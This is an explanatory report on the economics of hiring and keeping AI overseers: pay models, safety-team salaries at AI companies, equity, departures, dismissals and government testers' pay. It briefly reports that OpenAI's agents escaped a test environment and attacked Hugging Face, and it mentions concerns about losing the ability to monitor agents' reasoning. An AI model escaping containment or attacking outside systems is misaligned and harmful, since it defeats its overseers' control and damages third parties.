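# Recruiting and retaining capable people to oversee and audit AI systems

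## Who oversees AI systems, and how a job's terms decide who takes it

AI oversight is the work of checking artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. An overseer is anyone with such a job, regardless of employer. Some overseers test a model before its release, some examine a developer's safety claims, and others monitor a system in use and stop it when it goes wrong. Their work depends on skill, whatever their legal powers. A regulator with the right to inspect a model gains little from that right if nobody on its staff can tell a good test from a bad one.

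Personnel economics, the branch of economics that studies hiring and pay, examines how candidates compare the jobs open to them. A job's terms include its salary, how pay depends on results, its status and its purpose. These terms affect who takes the job and how hard they then work.

### The overseers

Company safety staff work for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and advise managers on whether a model is fit for release. They usually have the closest access to the system and the highest pay of any overseers, and the company whose product they check provides both.

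Government testers examine AI models, largely by agreement with the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known employer of this kind. Its staff report what they find but, unlike regulators, cannot fine anyone. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes how the European Union divides the work of regulation. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the sort that underlie chatbots. Each member state names a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate AI systems already on the market and impose fines. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 countries.

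Independent evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, test what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. They need access, and the developer usually decides how much to give. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have.

Auditors check a company's claims or practices against a standard and report the result. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies do similar work. They assess high-risk AI systems before they enter the market, and Marcelin notes that they must be independent of the system's provider and operator.

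The remaining group is probably the largest, and few of its members would call themselves AI overseers. They are people who supervise AI systems in everyday use, such as recruiters who review an AI system's ranking of applicants or bank employees who can overturn an automated credit refusal.

### What European law asks of people who supervise AI in use

The EU has at least started to define what competence means for these supervisors. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties for "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these as including systems in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

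The provider must design the system so that a person can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

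The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on these systems to December 2027 at the earliest but did not change that wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

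The Act's preamble does little to define the "necessary" competence, mentioning "an adequate level of AI literacy" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). The general duty on staff training has become looser, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Organisations once had to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to support its development without guaranteeing any specific level for any individual. Practice may be looser still. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart proves compliance. A chart can prove that somebody holds the post, but to learn whether that person catches errors, an inspector would need something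 like the resource-intensive experiments that *How to Test for Compliance* places at the far end of a range starting with simple checklists.

Neither article mentions pay. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so one firm may hire an expensive specialist while another trains whoever is cheapest, and both may claim to meet the same requirement. The labour market determines who will take the job at each salary.

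### The Roy model

A candidate's outside option is the best other job they could have, counting pay and other attractions. The standard account of how outside options sort people into jobs comes from the economist A. D. Roy, who wrote in 1951 about a community that lives by hunting rabbits and catching fish. *Self-selection* (Williams, 2015) phrases Roy's question as whether the people best suited to fishing will choose to fish.

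People take up whichever trade pays more for their own mix of skills, so the best fisher in the community will hunt if hunting pays her more. They sort into trades by comparative rather than absolute advantage (Autor, 2026, *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*). A trade can therefore lose its best practitioners even if nobody makes a mistake.

George Borjas applied the model to migration in 1987. Williams explains that migrants come disproportionately from the top of the home country's skill range if the destination rewards skill more than the home country does, and from the bottom if it rewards skill less. Earlier work had assumed that migration generally favours the able. The same reasoning applies to people choosing between industry and a government testing institute whose narrow pay scale rewards skill less. The prediction is adverse selection, meaning that the job's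 terms attract or keep weaker candidates because stronger ones have better options elsewhere.

### A worked example

Let *a* be a candidate's ability, which averages 1.5 among the people who might apply, and suppose the outside job pays £100,000 × *a* a year. An average candidate can then earn £150,000 elsewhere, and a candidate with *a* = 2 can earn £200,000.

An institute offers everyone a flat £150,000. Candidates with ability *a* could earn £100,000 × *a* elsewhere, so they accept only if their ability is 1.5 or lower. The offer equals the average candidate's outside pay, so nobody of above-average ability accepts.

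But salary is only part of what a job offers. Candidates also care about the mission, meaning the value they place on the work's purpose, and about status, which includes the respect of peers, a voice in decisions and a reputation that helps in later jobs. Economists value these by asking how much pay a candidate would give up for them. If the answer is £60,000, the job is worth £210,000 to every candidate, and anyone with *a* up to 2.1 accepts. A pay rise of £60,000 would have moved the limit by the same amount, at greater cost to the institute. Candidates above 2.1 still go elsewhere. The £60,000 can also vary, because people differ in how much they care about the purpose, and an overseer may come to value the mission less if nobody acts on their warnings.

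The institute could also use accountability-linked pay, which makes pay, promotion or continued employment depend on a measure of how well the person did the job. Suppose the institute can observe ability perfectly and offers 130*a* − 45, in thousands of pounds. A candidate with *a* = 1 would get £85,000, less than the £100,000 available outside, and declines. A candidate with *a* = 2 would get £215,000 and accepts. The contract matches outside pay at *a* = 1.5, the average, so only people at or above the average take the job. The average candidate earns £150,000 under both the flat wage and this contract, but the contract reverses which candidates want the job.

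### Selection and effort, attraction and retention

If an institute switched to such a contract and its results improved, the cause could be a selection effect, an effort effect, or both. The selection effect is the change in results from different people taking or leaving the job, and the effort effect is the change from the same people working differently.

Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, modelled how pay affects who takes a job at Safelite, a company that installs car windscreens and moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. In the model, an hourly wage comes with a minimum standard of output, and only workers in a middle band of ability take the job. Less able people find the standard too hard for the money, and more able people have better offers. Safelite's piece rate came with a guaranteed wage at about the old level, so the least able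 faced the same choice as before, while the most able could earn more by producing more. In the model, the bottom of the band therefore stays the same while the top rises, which raises average ability.

Output rose by 20 to 36 per cent, depending on what Lazear held constant; in the journal version, Lazear (2000) put the gain at 44 per cent per worker. On the 1996 figures, more than half of the gain came from effort, with the average worker fitting more windscreens. Some of the rest came from selection, partly because new recruits were better and partly because fewer of the most productive existing workers left.

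Terms that attract capable people may not retain them. Suppose someone joins the institute at the flat £150,000 with an ability of 1.4, which would earn her £140,000 elsewhere. Three years of testing AI models raise her ability to 1.8. She could now earn £180,000 elsewhere, so she leaves, although the institute's terms haven't changed and recruitment looks as healthy as ever. Pay compression, a narrowing of pay differences between stronger and weaker workers in the same job, makes such departures more likely.

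The Safelite case shows that pay can change who works somewhere, but not that overseers should be paid piece rates. Lazear concluded only that the method of pay matters, since hourly wages may save on monitoring and perhaps yield better work. The case for variable pay rests on selection as well as effort. *Output-Based Pay* (2003), a discussion paper on executives, argues that the usual incentive justification fits much of the data badly and that selection is consistent with many of the facts, because managers and industry specialists may have private information about a firm's prospects. But variable pay can attract people this way only if it is tied to a measure that they expect to reward them, and averted dangers are much harder to count than installed windscreens.

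### Why an overseer's quality is hard to measure

Suppose two reviewers each assess 20 AI systems, each system has a 1-in-50 chance of a serious flaw, and every missed flaw eventually comes to light. If the careful reviewer catches 90 per cent of flaws and the careless one catches 50 per cent, their chances of a clean record are 96 per cent and 82 per cent respectively. An employer who looks only at failures will therefore usually see two identical records, even though the careless reviewer misses flaws five times as often.

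A flaw may also surface years after the review, when the reviewer has changed jobs. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) points out that pay should depend on delayed information when that information is valuable, which is one reason to make executives wait before selling their shares. An institute could defer part of a salary in the same way, though a candidate with a good offer elsewhere may not want to wait.

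Better AI systems may make human oversight worse. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, describes the paradox that people trust automation more when it is accurate, and are then less likely to detect its failures. If that's right, as a system becomes more accurate, its overseers become more likely to lapse, and there are fewer failures to reveal this.

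The economist James Mirrlees showed that, in a simple model, paying a flat salary and punishing the rare disaster very severely comes arbitrarily close to the ideal, because an extremely bad outcome is overwhelming evidence that the worker slacked. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. In oversight, a disaster is also weaker evidence of slacking, since it can result from a developer's concealment or from a flaw that no available test would have found. A careful candidate might reasonably refuse a job that carried this risk.

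Some of an overseer's tasks go unmeasured. A manager can count the tests run and the reports delivered on time, but it's much harder to score an imaginative line of attack on a model, or the nerve to bring bad news to people who want to launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard theory of such jobs in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the test covers. Prendergast (1999) makes the general point that when pay depends on only some tasks, workers shift their activity towards those tasks and away from the rest.

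Holmström recounts how Wells Fargo, an American bank, rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer and measured their performance daily, until some of them opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation cost it far more. An evaluator paid a bonus for completed tests has a similar temptation to run the easy ones. People don't always give in to it. Measured quality at Safelite held up under piece rates, though the employer there could see when a windscreen was badly fitted.

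Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well and objectively. If the important task can't be measured at all and competes directly for the worker's time, the measurable task should carry no bonus. They also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. An institute could separate routine test-running from open-ended investigation and pay bonuses only for the routine work.

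Their argument, though, is about how a given worker spends time, and it doesn't address who takes the job. A flat wage keeps workers from neglecting unmeasured work, but in the worked example everyone above the average turned it down. An employer of overseers has to account for both effects.

### What noise does to selection

The earlier contract, which pays 130*a* − 45, assumes that the institute observes ability perfectly. Suppose the institute instead pays on a score that is half ability and half noise, where the noise averages 1.5 for everybody. A candidate with ability *a* can then expect a score of 0.5*a* + 0.75. Replacing *a* in the contract with this score gives expected pay of 65*a* + 52.5.

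Candidates accept if that is at least 100*a*, which means 52.5 is at least 35*a*, so *a* is at most 1.5. Strong candidates now decline and weak ones accept again. The contract still offers 130 for each unit of measured ability, but strong candidates expect bad luck to pull their scores down towards the average, and weak candidates expect good luck to raise theirs.

| Offer, in £ thousands | Value at *a* = 1 | Value at *a* = 1.5 | Value at *a* = 2 | Who accepts |
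|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside job, 100*a* | 100 | 150 | 200 | – |
| Flat wage of 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | *a* of 1.5 or lower |
| Flat wage plus mission worth 60 | 210 | 210 | 210 | *a* of 2.1 or lower |
| 130*a* − 45, perfect measurement | 85 | 150 | 215 | *a* of 1.5 or higher |
| Same contract, half noise | 117.5 | 150 | 182.5 | *a* of 1.5 or lower |

In general, a job attracts stronger candidates when its expected pay rises with ability faster than their outside options do. Noise in the score weakens the link between ability and pay, so expected pay can rise slowly with ability even when the contract pays much more for higher scores. In the example, ability must make up more than about 77 per cent of the score (100 divided by 130) before the contract attracts the stronger half.

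The institute could tie pay more strongly to the score, for example by paying 230 times the score minus 195, in thousands of pounds. Expected pay would then be 115*a* − 22.5, and only candidates at or above 1.5 would accept. But two equally able people whose scores differed by half a point through luck alone would end the year £115,000 apart, and most people dislike that gamble. In Holmström's formula for this trade-off, the best share of measured output to pass on to the worker is 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c*″), where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. A noisier measure therefore calls for a weaker link between score and pay, but the institute needs a stronger link to attract strong candidates.

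Mission helps here too. If it makes the job worth an extra 60 to every candidate, the half-noise contract appeals to everyone with an ability up to about 3.2.

The example makes the strong assumption that oversight and the outside job reward the same ability. In Autor's version of the Roy model, people have a separate skill for each job, and those who choose a job are better at it than average only if *σ*₁/*σ*₀ is greater than *ρ*. Here *σ*₁ is the spread in pay that skill produces in that job, *σ*₀ is the spread in the other job (both in logarithms, so that they compare percentage differences), and *ρ* is the correlation between the two skills. If pay in oversight has half the spread of pay in industry, the people who choose oversight are worse at it than the average candidate when the correlation is 0.8, but better when it is 0.3. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how closely a talent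 for finding faults in AI systems goes with a talent for building them, which has to be measured empirically.

### Reading the evidence on pay and recruitment

Studies of pay and recruitment often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely a quantity spreads around its average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about the 58th percentile, and an improvement of 0.5 would move them to about the 69th.

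Suppose ability in the worked example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the institute hires at random among those who accept. Under the flat wage, its recruits have an average ability of 1.10, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the average candidate. The mission raises that average to 1.39, a gain of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. An institute that interviews well could do better than random hiring, but only by choosing among the people who apply.

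The meaning of an effect reported in standard deviations depends on which group's standard deviation is used. A study of teachers may report a gain in standard deviations of pupils' test scores, which vary for many reasons besides the teacher. A gain of 0.1 on that scale may reflect a much larger difference relative to the variation among teachers.

Researchers can test whether a contract changes who applies by advertising the same post with different pay terms. They randomly choose which local labour markets see a fixed wage and which see accountability-linked pay, then compare the applicants. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the contract.

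Comparing the applicants shows only how the terms affect who applies. If she then compares the recruits' performance while the two groups work under different contracts, she again can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of effort. To separate them, she can randomly reassign the contracts after hiring, with some compensation so that nobody loses by the change. She can then measure the selection effect by comparing recruits who answered different advertisements but now work under the same contract, and the effort effect by comparing recruits who answered the same advertisement but now work under different contracts. Retention takes longer to measure because she has to wait to see who leaves. And a single employer's advertisement reaches people who already have the relevant training, so even a well-run experiment shows little about who would enter the profession if every employer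 changed its terms.

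## Safety staff inside the AI companies: pay, standing and departures

AI companies' job advertisements are public, so researchers can compare what a company offers the people who check its models with what it offers the people who build them. The advertisements also show what overseers who work elsewhere could be offered if they moved to an AI company. Researchers can't use them to measure how pay affects who applies for safety work, because companies don't set the advertised pay at random.

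### What the advertisements offer

Safety staff include alignment researchers, who study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also uses the term "preparedness" for the work of measuring and containing risks of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. Capability researchers make models more capable. Some work on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

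Some safety posts at OpenAI have the same base pay range as capability posts. *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a post for a senior red-teamer, has the same range as *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, which involves work on the company's reasoning models. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and *Research Engineer, Codex* share a higher range. The Codex post involves building agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agent safety post doesn't require previous safety experience, so a capability researcher could probably move into it without a pay cut.

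Some safety posts pay less. The pay range starts lower for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, who studies whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* post has a single pay figure instead of a range. OpenAI pays even less, at least at the bottom of the range, to engineers who build evaluations of its most advanced models.

The salary ranges in Anthropic's listings for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer, Pretraining* start at the same figure, but the top of the pretraining range is $350,000 higher. Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026), an April job-board listing, has the same pretraining range.

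| Company | Post | Work | Base pay, in $ thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Safety | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Reasoning models | Capability | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | Safety | 380–500 |
| OpenAI | Codex agents | Capability | 380–500 |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of reasoning | Safety | 250–445 |
| OpenAI | Threat modelling | Safety | 325 |
| OpenAI | Evaluation engineering | Evaluation | 205–380 |
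| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | 350–500 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capability | 350–850 |

The gap at Anthropic isn't new. In an earlier version of the alignment advertisement, the company offered $315,000 to $340,000, while the range for its *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* role was $315,000 to $560,000.

In the Roy model's terms, Anthropic rewards skill more in pretraining than in alignment. A researcher who would start at the bottom of either range loses no pay by choosing alignment, while one who could reach the top of both gives up $350,000 a year. The model predicts that she'll choose pretraining unless the mission is worth that much to her. OpenAI's matched ranges remove this incentive, at least in base pay.

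Advertised pay ranges are only a rough guide. A wide range may cover more levels of seniority. All these posts also come with equity (shares or similar rights in the company), but the advertisements don't include the amount.

In the last section's worked example, an employer could hire people for less than their market pay because they valued the work's purpose. OpenAI's matched pay ranges suggest that competition leaves little room for such a discount when the same people can do either job. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, Artur Balabanskyy, chief technology officer of TapForce, put AI safety researchers among the three most aggressively recruited groups, along with engineers who build large models and experts in distributed computing.

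AI companies also compete for overseers outside the United States. Anthropic has offered £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity, for a research post in Britain that appears to be in alignment. Government testers in London who are thinking of leaving can compare their salaries with this offer.

### The Head of Preparedness

The best-known safety salary is the one for OpenAI's next Head of Preparedness. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI would pay $555,000 a year plus equity, and OpenAI's job posting, *Head of Preparedness*, confirms the figure as base salary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned candidates that it would be "a stressful job".

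The $555,000 sum drew headlines, but it was roughly in line with the market. OpenAI has offered up to the same amount for an ordinary research post on its models, and Anthropic's pay range for pretraining goes up to $850,000.

In February 2026, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for a safety job listed at $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had been a product manager at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic in May 2025 (Mint, *'Things to move fast'*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role. Scandinaro wrote about the risk of irrecoverable harm and the shortage of time. One hire can't show how much the salary mattered. Because Scandinaro came from a competitor's safety team, the hire moved an overseer between companies without adding one to the field.

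OpenAI has had difficulty keeping someone in the post. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in 2025 to become an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Neither man left the company, so a count of resignations would not include either change.

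The post's terms include a loose form of accountability-linked pay. OpenAI reserves the right to change base pay according to "individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions", and its advertisements for capability researchers include the same clause. For an overseer, individual performance and company results can conflict. For example, a head of preparedness who rightly holds back a profitable model does the job well but worsens the company's results, at least for a while.

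### What unvested equity does

Equity creates the same conflict on a larger scale. A company usually grants a new employee shares in one block, but they vest gradually, and she loses any unvested shares if she leaves early.

Suppose a company grants a new overseer shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years, except that she receives none until she has worked there for six months. She then receives the first eighth, worth $150,000, and each further year of work brings another $300,000 on top of her salary. If the company's value has doubled after two years, her remaining shares are worth $1.2 million again, and each of the last two years brings $600,000. Another employer would have to match that as well as her salary, even though the company hasn't given her a rise.

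Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up equity of this kind when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and that Coxon left after four. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

As his remark suggests, equity also gives an overseer a stake in the product she checks. After the doubling, the overseer in the example has $2.4 million in vested and unvested shares, if she hasn't sold any. If she reports a flaw that delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 5 per cent, her shares lose $120,000 in value.

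Equity can also encourage caution, because a disaster that ruined the company would wipe out her shares. But the share price reflects only the losses that reach the company, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so equity gives her little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people. Vesting delays payment, as Holmström recommends when important information arrives late, but the amount she receives depends on the company's value and hardly at all on whether she caught the flaws.

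Employees who resign may keep a financial stake in the company. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and Mills reported that he still held OpenAI equity. He criticised both companies, so he would bear a small part of any loss in OpenAI's value that his criticism caused.

### Signs of standing

A well-paid overseer who has no influence may still leave, or stay and achieve little. Outsiders can see four signs of influence: authority over releases, access to computing power, the reporting line, and protection for people who raise concerns.

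The advertisements offer a voice in release decisions but no power to make them or to stop a release. OpenAI asks its Head of Preparedness to ensure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", and tells applicants for the red-team post that their insights will influence launches. By the time Candela stepped down, OpenAI had moved all its safety governance to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The committee's leaders serve one-year terms, which a company spokesperson described to Obsolete as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives. Short terms may also make it harder for a leader to build the authority to resist a launch.

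Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments. Balabanskyy, the TapForce executive, told TechTarget that research autonomy and strong computing resources matter as much as pay in keeping AI staff. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

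24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reports Leike's wider complaint that safety culture had given way to "shiny products". It also reports a different view from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. Schulman said he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in the field. He and Leike may have had different experiences, and OpenAI published no ongoing record of the pledge that outsiders could use to check what either man said.

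Anthropic made a more concrete commitment in August 2026, when it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move is better evidence of priorities than a four-year promise because the engineers have already changed jobs. But engineers who protect a company's systems from intruders don't necessarily judge whether a model is fit for release, and managers can return them to their old work.

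The reporting line for safety staff at OpenAI came into dispute after the company's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

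Both accounts agree that different people now lead work on different risks. Specialists may well understand their own areas better than a general team. But if each finds a risk just below the level that would justify a delay, somebody has to consider the findings together, and that person's authority matters more than the team's name. According to OpenAI, that person is Jain.

### The dismissals of October 2026

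Protection for people who raise concerns became a public issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gave its reasons for the firings in two statements. On 1 October it said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that OpenAI had ever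 dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that examined the attack. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang argued that staff would now expect to be fired without explanation if they raised concerns or worked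 closely with outsiders.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, since OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. The timing fits either account. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be free to say so. That supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent, but he lost his job about three weeks later. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to explain an incident to an outside evaluator constantly handles sensitive information and could break a rule while doing the job well.

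The effect on recruitment and retention depends on what other staff believe. According to CNBC, Balesni said his former colleagues were confused, afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. He isn't a neutral witness, and OpenAI disputes his description. But uncertainty alone can discourage people, because someone who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

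Unvested equity gives overseers more money to lose if they are dismissed for raising a concern. Suppose an overseer has $1.2 million in unvested shares and thinks that pressing a concern would raise her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. Her expected loss from pressing it is $60,000, not counting lost salary.

### Who left in 2026, and the reasons they gave

Four people publicly explained why they left OpenAI or Anthropic. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* describes two of these departures, both from early in the year. Zoe Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy at OpenAI, left because the company was experimenting with advertising in ChatGPT, where users had confided worries about health, relationships and money. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern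 our actions".

Coxon resigned in September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI systems that improve themselves. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so. Later that month David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team. According to Geo News, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

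All four gave reasons of principle, and none complained about pay. Coxon's case is the most convincing because he gave up something valuable. But he is an odd example of a departing overseer because he had spent three years on pretraining and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. His resignation shows that fear about AI can outweigh a large sum for someone who builds it, but it is weak evidence about people who have spent years checking AI systems.

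Some people with the same beliefs stay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. According to the Free Press Journal, Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, unless governments regulate more strongly or the companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent. People with these views may reasonably think they can reduce the danger more from inside. They may also have unvested shares, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counts.

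### Do safety staff leave over values rather than money?

Public resignations exaggerate how often safety staff leave over moral objections. A researcher who leaves because of a product decision has a reason to write an article about it, while someone who leaves for a higher salary usually doesn't, and a person who stays for the money has even less reason to say so. Journalists therefore hear mostly from people with moral objections, whatever the true proportions. The companies' critics can't work out those proportions because they don't know how many safety staff left, where they went or how many considered leaving but stayed.

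Money can also influence when someone resigns on principle. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Equity that discourages an overseer from resigning in her first year may make it easier for her to resign once it has vested, because she can use it to cover a period without a salary.

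The evidence suggests that some people leave over values, and at least one gave up a lot to do so. Better pay would probably not have kept them, though more authority or a different decision about a product might have. This doesn't show that pay has little effect on other staff.

The resignations also don't show whether the people who leave are better at the work than those who stay. The two groups may differ mainly in how much they mind being overruled. If those who mind most leave first, a safety team could keep its technical ability but become less willing to object to a launch, and a test of skill wouldn't detect the change.

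The companies could test part of the claim with their own records. If money plays no part, safety staff should be about as likely to resign in the month before a block of shares vests as in the month after. A jump in resignations after vesting would show that money had kept some of them from leaving sooner, whatever reasons they gave when they left.

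## Government testers and regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States

To oversee AI, governments have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as AI companies do. They can't offer shares, and they set most salaries by public pay scales. Britain, the European Union and the United States each offer different terms.

The EU's AI Office can fine developers, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

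| | Britain: AISI | EU: AI Office | US: CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 (September 2026) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) | Bands ZP-IV and ZP-V; general federal ceiling of $195,200 (2025) |
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025); over 100 technical (June 2026) | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) | "Tiny", according to ABC News (November 2026) |
| Budget | £66m a year (June 2026); £120m more announced in October 2026 | €46.5m (reported autumn 2025) | About $10m a year (November 2026) |
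| Hiring route | Up to six stages; any nationality possible; some secondments | EU citizens only; database, tests and interview (July 2026) | Direct hire, without ranking of candidates |
| Length of job | No minimum in the advertisement (September 2026) | One year, extendable to six in total (July 2026) | Extendable up to four years |
| Vacancies | Chief technology officer left full-time post (September 2026) | About 40 jobs planned for 2027; lead scientific adviser missing in autumn 2025, later status unclear | No permanent director (November 2026) |

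### How Britain gets round its own pay scale

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its specialists a civil service salary plus a technical allowance, which nearly doubles the salary at the highest level. Its advertisement for the *Misuse Red Team*, which attacks the safeguards of advanced models, lists five pay levels. A recruit at the lowest level gets a base salary of £39,850 and an allowance of £25,150 to £35,150, for a total of £65,000 to £75,000. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The top two levels have the same base, so a promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance.

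The allowance also makes the pay scale steeper, since the highest base salary is 1.9 times the lowest, while the highest total is 2.2 times the lowest. In the Roy model, a steeper scale makes it easier to keep strong candidates, because industry pay also rises steeply with skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Expression of Interest*, for people with ideas about controlling future AI agents, lists the same five levels, so AISI hasn't made an exception for one team. Both advertisements place the jobs outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff.

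AISI also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. At the top level the contribution is about £21,600 a year, and it would be £42,000 if the allowance counted. It equals nearly 18 per cent of the lowest total salary and 15 per cent of the highest, so it slightly narrows the relative pay gap that the allowance widens.

Anthropic offers at least £250,000 for a research post in Britain, which is £105,000 more than AISI's top salary. Income tax and national insurance would take 47 per cent of the difference at English rates for 2026–27, leaving about £56,000 a year. For a tester at the top level who could get that job, staying would make sense only if she valued AISI's other attractions at that amount or more, plus whatever she thinks Anthropic's shares are worth.

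### Tours of duty

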